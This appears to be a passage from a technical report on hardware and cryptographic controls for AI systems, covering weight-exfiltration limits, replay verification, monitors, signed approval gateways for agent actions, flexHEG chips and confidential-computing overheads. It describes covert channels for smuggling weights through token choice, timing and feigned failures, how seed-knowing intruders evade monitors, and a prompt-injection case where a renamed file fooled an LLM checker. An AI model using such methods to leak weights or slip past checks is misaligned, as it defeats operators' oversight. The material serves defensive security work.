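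The limit holds only under several assumptions. The verification server must work as specified, and its output must be restricted so that data cannot leak through it. The log must be complete, and nobody must be able to predict which entries the server will check. Every outgoing message must answer an incoming one. The intruder must also be unable to choose the seed, because otherwise they could try many seeds until the model's genuine reply contained the data they wanted to send.

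Hardware at the boundary could support some of these assumptions. Hashes from the Secure Gateway Device would expose changes to the log, and the four-field gateway described earlier rejects any reply without a waiting request. A replay cannot reproduce the timestamps and identifiers that many chatbot services attach to their replies, but the four-field gateway has no fields for them.

### How many replies to check

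Checking every reply would require a second cluster, so the inspector checks a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector picks k records at random, each pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. All k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k, and the inspector finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of records would fail a check, the chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 percent. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are as informative for a billion records as for a million.

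However, a thief may need far less than 0.1 percent of the traffic. The chatbot generates about 6.3 trillion replies of five kilobytes each year. A thief who replaced 200 million of them with pieces of the weights would have the whole terabyte but would have falsified only about 0.003 percent of the year's records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of finding a false record would be only 10 percent. Raising it to 96 percent would take about 100,000 checks. These would still take little compute, since 100,000 replies contain about as many tokens as the cluster generates in half a second. An operator should therefore base the number of checks on the smallest theft that matters.

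The operator also has to keep checking throughout the year. The terabyte could leave as text alone in 17 minutes, so a check the following month would reveal the theft but not prevent it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a service could hold its replies until they pass verification and regenerate those that fail. That would stop a theft in progress, but every reply would need checking and customers would have to wait.

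The formula also assumes that each check gives a clear answer. A wrong hash gives one, but a mismatched token may have an innocent cause. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token, checking 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would wrongly flag about 10,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to decide when suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a way to check outputs after they leave. In the paper's tests, 41 to 87 percent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm set to go off at the first token the earlier classifier defined as "dangerous" was triggered by nearly every honest stream of 250 replies, but it missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seeds.

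Their monitor instead checks for mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain, and adds up the evidence over many replies. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the server produces more such mismatches than an honest one would. The monitor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 200. If the server is honest, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200. Possible error in estimating the honest rate adds another 0.5 percent, so the total chance of a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used for the estimate.

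The monitor caught every simulated intruder who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seeds could confine themselves to near-ties. The monitor still caught every such stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but none that leaked about 0.030 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model produced more honest mismatches, which made the intruder harder to detect.

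A real service would have far more than 250 replies to learn from. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also estimated each model's honest rate from only 125 replies, so a larger sample might make the monitor more sensitive. Even so, the results are a good reason to keep the seeds away from the server that runs the model, for example by picking the tokens on a separate, isolated machine.

### What could still get out

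Cankaya and colleagues apply Rinberg's limit to a large cluster. A token chosen freely from Qwen3's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is roughly 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, produces 400 million tokens per second. Its output could therefore hide about 40 megabits, or five megabytes, per second. At that rate, one terabyte would leave in 2.3 days.

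This is a worst case, because it assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the attacker controls every reply. The 0.1-bit figure comes from tests of one mid-sized model, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a frontier model. But the estimate leaves out compression. The 16-fold compression described earlier would cut the time from 2.3 days to three and a half hours.

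Replay verification still improves on a bandwidth cap alone. With only a cap, a cautious operator had to set f, the thief's share of the cap in the earlier formula for theft time, to 100 percent. The 200,000 GPUs send about two gigabytes of plain text per second, so a hidden capacity of five megabytes per second corresponds to an f of 0.25 percent. If the assumptions behind replay hold, the operator can use this measurement to justify a low f.

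The other channels are much smaller. With a re-timing window of 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, an attacker could send about 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets in it. They could send far more by varying the order in which packets from different connections leave. Cankaya and colleagues would remove most of this capacity by having the warden send a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order. An attacker could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

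The operator of a monitored site could also fake a machine failure and send a signal through the point where a reply breaks off. Meta's records from training Llama 3 suggest one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs. If replies can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each break carries at most 13 bits. An inspector can look for unusual failure rates, and the warden could add fake failures to obscure the signal.

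| Channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens, after replay verification | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets per window, on one link | 1,900 bits per second | 130 years |
| Feigned failures | 1,200 bits per day | 18 million years |

Even the slowest channel could leak a small secret. Feigned failures could send out the 256-bit data key in about five hours, so the key still needs protection even when outputs are checked.

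### Making inference repeatable

Nearly all the remaining capacity for hiding data comes from rounding differences. If a replay reproduced every calculation exactly, the verifier could accept only one token at each position, and an intruder could no longer hide data in the choice of words. Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same request and seed always give exactly the same result.

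One way to make a rerun match the original output is to record the conditions of each run, including which requests the GPU processed together, and recreate them for the check. Cankaya and colleagues note that many inference programs already give identical results under identical conditions. However, checking one reply this way means rerunning the whole batch of requests it was processed with. Another way is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests they handle. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published such kernels in September 2025, and the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang have since added modes based on the idea.

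These modes are not yet reliable enough to assume an exact match. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models assign to every possible next token, bit by bit. One test, which closely resembles replay verification, compared a reply written token by token with the same reply read back in a single pass. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four production set-ups matched in all 384 comparisons, while the fourth matched in only 3. On Gemma3-4B, the best set-up matched in 192 and the others in 5 or fewer. Most of these differences would not change the chosen token, but any of them could if the top scores were nearly tied.

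Vosti, an inference program by Qin and colleagues, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling and stored intermediate results do not affect the scores, although the proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than the ordinary modes. It runs on only one GPU, so it could not serve the one-terabyte chatbot, and it does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

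Speed has been the other obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification in January 2026. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had described a faster method, which pads batches to controlled sizes so that it can use the ordinary fast kernels. On three large models, it was 15 to 324 percent faster than batch-invariant inference. It works best when many requests run at once and all of them need deterministic answers, as they would under replay verification.

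DeepSeek-V4 is the most encouraging example from a large model. According to Cankaya and colleagues, its developer has released deterministic kernels for this mixture-of-experts model and claims that they reduce speed only slightly. If that holds elsewhere, large services could adopt deterministic inference without losing much capacity.

Two proposals would also reduce the hidden capacity without exact repetition. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are almost tied, the server should choose between them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the cluster send about 50 candidate tokens and their scores to the warden. The warden would add a little noise to hide the rounding differences, then choose the token itself. They estimate this would add only microseconds per token. Neither team has tested its idea.

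Exact repetition also makes the verifier dependent on the operator's hardware and software. Vosti's guarantee, for instance, does not extend to a different GPU type or compiler version. To check old records after the operator has replaced its chips, an inspector would need to keep some of the old chips or use software that imitates their rounding exactly. Researchers have built accurate models of the arithmetic units in NVIDIA's chips, but Cankaya and colleagues say someone would still have to extend this work to whole inference systems.

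## Can hardware require approval before an output takes effect?

Hardware can require approval by rejecting every message that lacks a valid signature. A checker examines each output an AI system proposes, an HSM signs the output if it passes, and a gateway or the receiving system acts only on signed outputs. The hardware enforces the checker's decision but cannot verify that the decision was right. Researchers have built prototypes of the signing step and the gateway. A more ambitious version, which would seal an approving processor in with every AI chip, has only been proposed.

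Replay verification can confirm that the approved model wrote a reply, but the reply can still do harm if another system carries out an instruction in it, such as an order to pay someone. Requiring approval before the instruction takes effect addresses this danger.

### A payment proposed by an AI agent

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending e-mail or running programs. Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices and proposes paying £4,800 for invoice 1177. A separate program, the checker, confirms that the company ordered the goods and that the account number matches the supplier's file, then asks the HSM to sign the payment order. The HSM signs with its private key. The payment gateway holds the matching public key, which lets it verify signatures but not create them. The agent has no access to the HSM, so it cannot get a signature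 itself.

An intruder may still copy, delay or alter an order on its way to the gateway, so the signature has to cover several fields:

| Signed field | Example | What an intruder could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Pay £4,800 to account 3021 for invoice 1177 | Change the amount or the account after approval |
| Destination | The payment gateway at the company's main bank | Send a copy to a second bank that accepts the same key, so that the company pays twice |
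| Expiry | 3 p.m. today | Hold the order back and send it after the company has cancelled the contract |
| Sequence number | 60,412 | Send the same order again |

The same fields would protect a software release that an agent wrote. The content is the program's hash, the destination is the product that may install it, and the sequence number is the version. Checking the sequence number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. An operator could also use these fields to protect the bandwidth cap by having the gateway raise its data budget only on a signed order.

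*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) specifies a similar list for agents that use online services, but the design has not yet been fully implemented. The software that runs the agent fills in the destination from the live network connection. If the model supplied the destination, a malicious e-mail could cause the model to name an attacker's server. The receiving service also sends a single-use challenge, as the key broker does before it releases a model's key.

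In Ganesan's design, a person sets limits in advance by signing a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and the date the permission ends. Each of the agent's requests includes the mandate's hash, so the service can tell which limits apply. For each high-risk action, the person also gets a summary on their phone and signs to approve that one action. The agent cannot reuse this approval for another action.

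### One approval for the whole order

The gateway must verify the complete order before passing on any part of it. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) demonstrated the danger of checking piece by piece for a different action, starting a calculation on an AI accelerator. Software starts the calculation by writing 12 values into the accelerator's registers, which hold its settings. The values include the data's addresses and the size of the calculation, and the last is the start command.

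In a software model, El-Hadedy took 1,000 pairs of approved jobs and joined the beginning of one to the end of the other at each of the 11 possible places. A rule that authenticated each value separately accepted all 11,000 spliced jobs, because every value came from an approved job. In 8,000 of them, the accelerator started a calculation that nobody had approved. A rule that authenticated each job as a whole rejected all 11,000. A payment gateway that checked fields separately could similarly accept a payment that combined the amount from one approved order with the account from another.

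El-Hadedy then built the stricter rule into an FPGA. A separate circuit board approves each job and encrypts it together with a sequence number. The gate, the processor's only route to the accelerator's registers, decrypts the job into a holding area, checks it, records the number as used, and only then writes the values to the accelerator. In tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to submit an altered or repeated job. It added about ten microseconds to each start. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that, for any input, the gate writes to the accelerator only after the cipher circuit has reported a valid approval. The proof does not cover whether the cipher circuit reports correctly. For that, El-Hadedy relied on NIST's test data and the experiments.

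The gate records the number before it releases the job because a failure could occur between the two steps. If it released the job first and failed before recording the number, someone could run the job again. When it records the number first, the worst outcome is that an approved job never runs and needs a new approval, which for a payment is better than paying twice.

To keep the circuit simple, the gate stores only the highest number it has accepted. If payment 60,413 arrived before payment 60,412, the gate would permanently reject 60,412, so a busy payment system would need to track a range of recent numbers. A reset erases the gate's memory, so trusted software must load a new key at every restart to make old approvals useless. El-Hadedy assumes that an intruder can neither reset the FPGA nor load a different bitstream.

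In the prototype, the approving board and the gate share one secret key instead of using public-key signatures, so anyone who extracted the key from the gate could forge approvals. A gateway that holds only a public key avoids this weakness, although its owner still has to stop anyone from replacing that key.

An approval also does not protect data that it only refers to. The prototype fixes the addresses from which the accelerator reads its data, but an intruder can still change the data stored there. A payment order has the same gap if it refers to "the attached invoice" without including the invoice's hash.

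### What a circuit can decide by itself

A circuit can check anything that depends only on the message or a short stored list. For a payment order, it can check the format and size, verify the signature, compare the amount with a limit, look up the account in a list and count the day's payments. A person or a more complex program has to check whether the invoice is genuine and whether the goods arrived, because that depends on facts outside the message.

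Operators can sometimes judge an output in advance, so that the circuit only has to make a simple comparison. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe an agent that signs changes to a program. If a developer has already reviewed the exact change, they register its hash before the agent starts work, and the software in front of the HSM refuses to request a signature for anything else. If the agent has to find and fix the bug itself, nobody can know the hash in advance, so the software asks a language model whether the request fits the user's original instruction. If the model doesn't flag a problem, the software asks a person.

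Sambrook and Sovio tested a prototype with an emulated HSM and confirmed that it also worked with a TPM, a small security chip. They attacked the prototype with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 18.1 percent of 144 trials without the protections and in none with them.

The language model contributed less to this result than it might seem. It sees the request's details, such as the file's name and size, but not the file's contents. When an attacker replaced the expected file, contract.txt, with one called contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the model approved the substitute in all 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on a person, who must confirm any request that nobody committed to beforehand. That person can also make mistakes, especially after approving hundreds of harmless requests.

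The HSM cannot correct a bad decision, because it signs any request that arrives through a valid session. This is the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a component into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. A valid signature proves only that the checker approved the request. If the checker accepts a forged invoice, the HSM signs the order, the gateway accepts the signature and the bank pays. Intruders who take over the checker can get genuine signatures for anything they like, as has happened with real HSMs.

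Simple limits in hardware can still reduce the damage. Suppose the checker wrongly approves one in 1,000 fraudulent orders. An attacker who submits 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the hardware accepts only ten proposals a day, the chance falls to 1 percent per day, and a daily spending limit caps the loss. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. The contract test shows that this assumption may be wrong, since an attacker who finds a convincing file name could succeed every time.

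Keeping the agent away from the signing step also prevents it from getting an output approved through its text alone. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a corporate reporting system in which agents propose the next step and draft the report, but cannot create signatures or release signed documents. A verifier allows a step only after it has cryptographically verified the instructions in force. If it cannot verify them, it blocks the step. Verifying the instructions does not ensure that the figures in the report are correct.

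Human approval is practical for a company that makes 100 payments a day, but impossible for the public chatbot from the earlier example, which can send about 200,000 replies per second. An automatic judge would have to approve those replies.

### How much judgement fits in the data path?

A circuit can classify network traffic within microseconds, but it is far from able to judge text that quickly. In *FENIX*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a network switch that combines an ordinary programmable switching chip with an FPGA. The switching chip records packet lengths and the time between packets for each connection. It sends these figures for the latest nine packets to the FPGA, where a small neural network classifies the connection.

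The network takes 1.2 microseconds on average to reach a result, while a comparison system that sent its measurements to an ordinary processor needed more than a millisecond. In one test, FENIX sorted encrypted traffic into seven types, such as chat, e-mail and video. In another, it sorted traffic from harmless and malicious programs into 12 types. The paper's summary reports over 90 percent accuracy, but the detailed results give macro-F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91, depending on the test and the version of the network. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, gives every category equal weight, and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

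Traffic is easier to classify because the neural network takes only 18 numbers as input and has a short list of possible outputs. Applications also produce different traffic patterns. A video stream sends many large packets in a steady flow, while a chat sends small ones at irregular intervals. The neural network can learn these patterns without interpreting the packets' contents.

The meaning of a sentence depends on its wording and its context. "Send the balance to the new account" may be a routine instruction or a fraud, depending on who owns the account and what the two sides agreed. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a reply. Judging a reply therefore requires general knowledge as well as the context, and a language model stores that knowledge in a very large number of weights.

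The FPGA in FENIX has about ten megabytes of on-chip memory, which is too little for the weights of a language model. A model with one billion parameters takes up a gigabyte even at one byte per parameter. An FPGA can read a larger model from external memory, but this takes much longer. El-Hadedy's prototype ran a small language model on an FPGA smaller than the one in FENIX. Each pass required 210 matrix multiplications of roughly one or two milliseconds each, so one pass took well over a tenth of a second. A faster FPGA would shorten that time, but not to a microsecond.

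FENIX also runs its neural network on only a sample of the traffic. While a connection waits for its result, the switch keeps forwarding packets using a simpler set of rules. An approval gate could do neither, because it has to hold every message until it gets a decision. Changing the structure of FENIX's neural network usually means regenerating the circuit, which would be a serious drawback for a text filter that developers have to update in response to new attacks.

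A better arrangement for a chatbot would run a checking model outside the gateway, on ordinary accelerators. The checking model would read each reply, and the gateway would hold the reply until a signature approving it arrived. The gateway's circuit would remain small enough to verify, but the customer would have to wait for the check. If the service displayed words as the chatbot produced them, the checking model would have to approve the reply in pieces, and pieces that are harmless on their own can form a harmful answer.

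### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

The gates described so far control messages on their way to another system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling the AI chip itself. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to all the data and instructions that pass between them. It could certify what the AI chip has done, or block work that breaks a set of rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal.

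Suppose such a rule limited the computing power used to train a model to ten units. Three chips contribute two, three and four units, and each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the intermediate results it passes on. The next processor adds up the receipts, gets nine, and blocks the following step if it needs two more units. An outside inspector could receive a signed statement that the total stayed below the limit, without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

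Another rule could require a model's weights to be encrypted before they leave the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could read them. This resembles attested key release, except that the rule would still apply wherever the weights went.

The case for flexHEGs starts from rivalry between states. A government is unlikely to restrain its own AI industry unless it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same, and ordinary inspections could expose secrets to rivals. A guarantee processor could report compliance and keep everything else private. Its owners could update the rules as the technology changed, without negotiating a new treaty each time. Because the hardware would enforce the rules, they would also bind groups that do not fear punishment.

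Petrie and colleagues argue that states would have reasons to keep to such an agreement. In their simple model, it holds as long as cheating gives a state at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race for dominance, states see at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in racing without coordination, and they value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on what governments believe, so the model cannot predict whether any real agreement would last.

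### Can anyone build it in time?

A flexHEG would be difficult to build, partly because of its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found four devices on sale with the highest physical security rating under the US standard for cryptographic modules. All four are small cryptographic processors. A modern AI chip, however, can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure would have to let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne also judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

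That weakness matters less if the aim is only to prove what happened. An enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering would then be enough, because nobody could easily open thousands of them without leaving traces. To enforce rules, the enclosure must also detect the attack and disable the chip before the attacker can switch off the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling the chip with a burst of high voltage, built-in fuses or a small charge of heat-producing material, but a false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip.

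Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the hardware, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, they would not have finished before the end of 2028.

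They therefore also consider adding the guarantee processor to existing machines, most promisingly by replacing or reprogramming the network card. This would be quicker, but an attacker could separate a network card from the accelerator more easily than a circuit inside the chip. Software that records work inside a TEE would be quicker still and could help prove what a machine had done, but it could not stop the owner from running different software. One early prototype measures a chip's power consumption but falls well short of the full design.

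Even a perfect device would have the same difficulty as a payment gateway in interpreting what it checks. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip cannot distinguish a user searching for flaws in a computer system to repair them from one searching to exploit them. The guarantee processor can count calculations, but many definitions of a safe model are still too vague to turn into a rule. An operator could also evade a size limit by training several smaller models and connecting them outside the devices, although Petrie and colleagues expect the result to be less capable than one large model.

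### Who writes the rules, and who can switch the chips off?

The power to write the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must jointly approve each change. David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted permanent rules limiting future ones, so that no update could make the devices spy on their owners. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions probably could not include this protection. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to detect one, and get that firmware right the first time. Without this protection, owners have to trust whoever holds the keys that sign updates.

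Requiring several rival states to sign makes it harder for any one of them to misuse the rules, but it also lets them block each other. This is dangerous because the proposal also suggests that a chip should stop working unless it installs an update every few months, for example every three. If the signatories disagreed for longer than that, every chip under the agreement could stop. Governments would also need reasons to trust the hardware before they accepted such a system. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the non-technical conditions for that trust. Petrie and colleagues expect states to review each other's designs, monitor the factories and take sample chips apart.

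The power to disable chips creates the most obvious opportunity for abuse. A flexHEG could require an operating licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Expiry works better than a command to stop, because the owner controls the network connection and could block the command. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a competitor or a political opponent by not renewing its licence. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse".

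One proposal would let owners keep a minimum set of permitted uses after losing a licence, such as running small groups of chips or running models that an authority has already approved, so they would keep some computing power whatever the authority did. However, the authority could not reliably force owners to update these permissions, so a loophole in them could remain open for as long as the chips worked.

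The alternative is to use the devices only to produce evidence, with no power to block anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. That seems overstated, because a government could order companies to hand over the evidence, and reliable records would make such an order easier to enforce. Still, if a company refused, its chips would keep working, and the dispute would go to a court or a negotiation.

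## What do these controls cost?

Releasing a key from an HSM adds seconds each time a model loads. Running the model inside TEEs (confidential computing) can reduce its speed by a few percent with well-tuned software and by more than a third without it. An FPGA gateway adds from microseconds to a tenth of a second to each message, depending on whether it also hides the timing. Staff time, outages and restrictions on research may well cost more than these delays, but hardly anyone has published measurements of them.

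### Each time a server loads the model

The HSM has little work to do. If the chatbot's 100,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight, 12,500 servers request a key when the whole site restarts after a power cut. For each server, the HSM decrypts the data key and seals it for the loader. Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, a product brief from July 2026, lists 17,000 AES-GCM operations per second for the fastest model and 2,000 for the slowest. The main calculation in sealing is a key agreement, and Entrust's *nShield 5c HSM* lists 21,970 of these per second for the fastest model and 2,080 for the slowest. At these rates, the HSM's share of the restart takes under two seconds on the fastest models and about 12 seconds on the slowest.

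Moving the weights to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode because the CPU has to encrypt them first. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured transfer speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, where the speed without protection was 51.6. Using more CPU cores did not help, because only one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU.

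If eight GPUs share the one-terabyte model, each receives 125 gigabytes, which takes 36 seconds at the slower rate instead of 2.4. The delay would matter little for a server that restarts once a day, since fetching the file from storage over a 100-gigabit link already takes 80 seconds. It would matter more for a service that keeps switching models or holds part of a model in the server's main memory. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start of the TEE, but NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time step at startup that does not slow individual requests.

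### Each token generated in a TEE

NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing keeps "up to 98%" of normal performance comes from a 2026 benchmark of Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. The company ran the model on a server with Blackwell-generation B300 GPUs, handling 4 to 256 requests at a time. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens generated per second) by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with prompts and replies of 1,024 tokens each, and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with prompts of 8,192 tokens. The 98 percent figure is therefore near the best case. In the worst case, the server kept 92.5 percent of its normal throughput. NVIDIA's results table omits the wait before the first token, which matters to anyone using a chatbot.

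According to NVIDIA, the overhead has two sources. One is the time it takes to submit work to the GPU. A CPU runs a model by sending the GPU a long series of small jobs, called kernels, and in confidential mode every submission crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per submission in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. In their test of a model with nine billion parameters, each decoding step, which calculates the next token for every reply in progress, needed about 185 submissions. The extra 12 microseconds per submission lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

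Engineers can avoid most of this overhead by recording the series of jobs once, as a "CUDA graph", and submitting the recording all at once. In a synthetic test, confidential mode lengthened a decoding step by 141 percent without a graph and by 4 percent with one.

The other source of slowdown is the slow link between CPU and GPU. Little data crosses it once the weights are loaded, but the GPU has to return the chosen tokens after every step. Normally the GPU starts the next step while those tokens are being copied. In confidential mode, the standard version of the inference program SGLang waited for each copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced throughput by 34 to 39 percent on one GPU. After they moved the copying to a separate thread, the loss was about 1 percent in a typical test and 6.5 percent in the worst, though they measured this on a different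 model.

For models that span several GPUs, encrypting the links between the GPUs also reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. With replies of 2,048 tokens, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3 percent of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. With replies of 256 tokens, it lost 14 percent on eight GPUs. The loss is larger for short replies because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and the added delay is spread over fewer tokens. At 1,024 tokens, about the length of the chatbot's replies, two tests gave losses of 5 and 7 percent.

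Confidential mode can raise the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid conclude that it does not raise energy use, since a waiting GPU draws less power, but that is true only of energy per hour. In their worst single-GPU test, power fell by 21 percent and output by 39 percent, so each token took about 29 percent more energy. With tuned software, the increase practically disappears.

They work at Confidential.ai, which is separate from NVIDIA but may have its own interest in reporting low overheads. Other teams have reported higher overheads, mostly on older GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested two models on a single H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential throughput.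 As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

The wait for the first token rose by 21.8 and 27.8 percent in the same tests. Those tests sent five or more requests per second to a machine that completed at most about 1.5 per second in the study's other experiment. If the requests were of similar length, they spent most of the wait in a queue. In the other experiment, near full load, the wait rose by only 1.7 to 9.7 percent. But the larger model reached its maximum load sooner in confidential mode, so Wang and colleagues advise operators to start with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity.

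*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst recent result, for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200. Its throughput overhead was 62.8 percent with one request at a time and 35.0 percent with 64. The delay between tokens rose by 73.9 and 35.2 percent respectively, which suggests that *EnclaveX* also divided the difference in throughput by the slower result. The actual loss of throughput would then be roughly 39 and 26 percent. At the other extreme, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of only 4 to 8 percent on H100s.

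These teams used different models, programs and loads, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from the hardware. But the results from Asad and Grunseid show that software alone can turn a small loss into a very large one. To serve the same traffic, the chatbot would need about 3,100 extra GPUs if it lost 3 percent of its throughput and about 21,000 if it lost 17.5 percent, so an operator should test its own model before ordering hardware.

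Homomorphic encryption, the main cryptographic alternative, performs calculations on data without decrypting them, but it is far slower, with an overhead that Chrapek and colleagues put at up to 10,000 times. They also ran models in TEEs on ordinary CPUs, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10 percent when the model fitted on one processor and by 12 to 24 percent when it ran across two.

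Training slows down more than inference because it exchanges more data between GPUs. On eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers or a tuned mixture-of-experts model, and 24 percent longer with a dense model using 8-bit numbers. These slowdowns are much smaller than those in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), where steps on four earlier GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL slowed down the most, with steps taking 41.6 times as long before tuning and 3.03 times as long after.

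### Each signature

An operator might have an HSM sign every token to detect any text inserted after a check. The chatbot generates 200 million tokens per second. With P-256, a common elliptic-curve method, the fastest Thales model makes 22,000 signatures per second and the fastest Entrust model makes 23,890. If each HSM made 20,000 signatures per second, the site would need 10,000 of them. If they matched Thales' specifications, they would draw 840 kilowatts, and one would fail about every 17 hours. Each signature takes up 64 bytes, nearly 13 times the size of the five bytes of text it protects.

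Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are slower. Entrust lists 2,160 signatures per second for ML-DSA-65, one such standard, so signing every token would take about 93,000 of Entrust's fastest HSMs.

Signing whole replies is much more realistic. The chatbot sends 200,000 replies per second, and ten HSMs could sign them all with P-256. This would suit a gateway that has to approve each output separately.

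A hash tree reduces the overhead further for records that someone checks later. Suppose a batch contains four messages, A, B, C and D. A circuit hashes each message, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's hashes together. It hashes those two results into a single value, the root, and the HSM signs only the root. To prove that C was in the batch, the operator shows C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. Anyone can recompute the root from these and check the signature.

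If the circuit closes a batch every 10 milliseconds, the HSM makes 100 signatures per second, however many messages each batch holds. Entrust's slowest model could keep up, since it can make 270 ML-DSA-65 signatures per second. Each batch would contain two million tokens, so the proof for one token would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Each token would then carry a proof ten times the size of an ordinary signature. If each entry is a whole reply instead of a token, a batch has 2,000 entries and a proof needs 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, which is small beside a five-kilobyte reply.

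If a message can't leave until it is signed, batching delays it by an average of five milliseconds plus the time to sign. Batching also prevents the HSM from applying rules such as spending limits to individual messages, because the HSM receives only the tree's root. The checker has to apply those rules before a message enters the tree.

### Each message through a gateway

A circuit that checks a simple format adds almost no delay. At 100 gigabits per second, the gateway needs 0.4 microseconds to receive the chatbot's 5,007-byte reply. Cankaya and colleagues note that commercial FPGA network cards and taps run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second with negligible delay. Checking complicated formats such as JSON is much slower.

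Re-timing adds more delay because the gateway holds packets. Cankaya and colleagues assume a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for a decoding step. A customer reading a streamed reply would wait that much longer for the first word, but the delay would not grow with each later word, because the model keeps generating while the gateway holds its packets. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take at most 30.1 seconds instead of 30. An AI agent that makes 200 calls to outside services, one after another, would take up to 20 seconds longer if the gateway delayed only its outgoing messages.

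The delay would be much more serious if the model had to wait for the gateway after every token, as in the proposal to let the gateway choose among candidate tokens. If that exchange passed through the re-timing stage, the same reply would take 40 to 130 seconds, so a designer would have to route the exchange around that stage.

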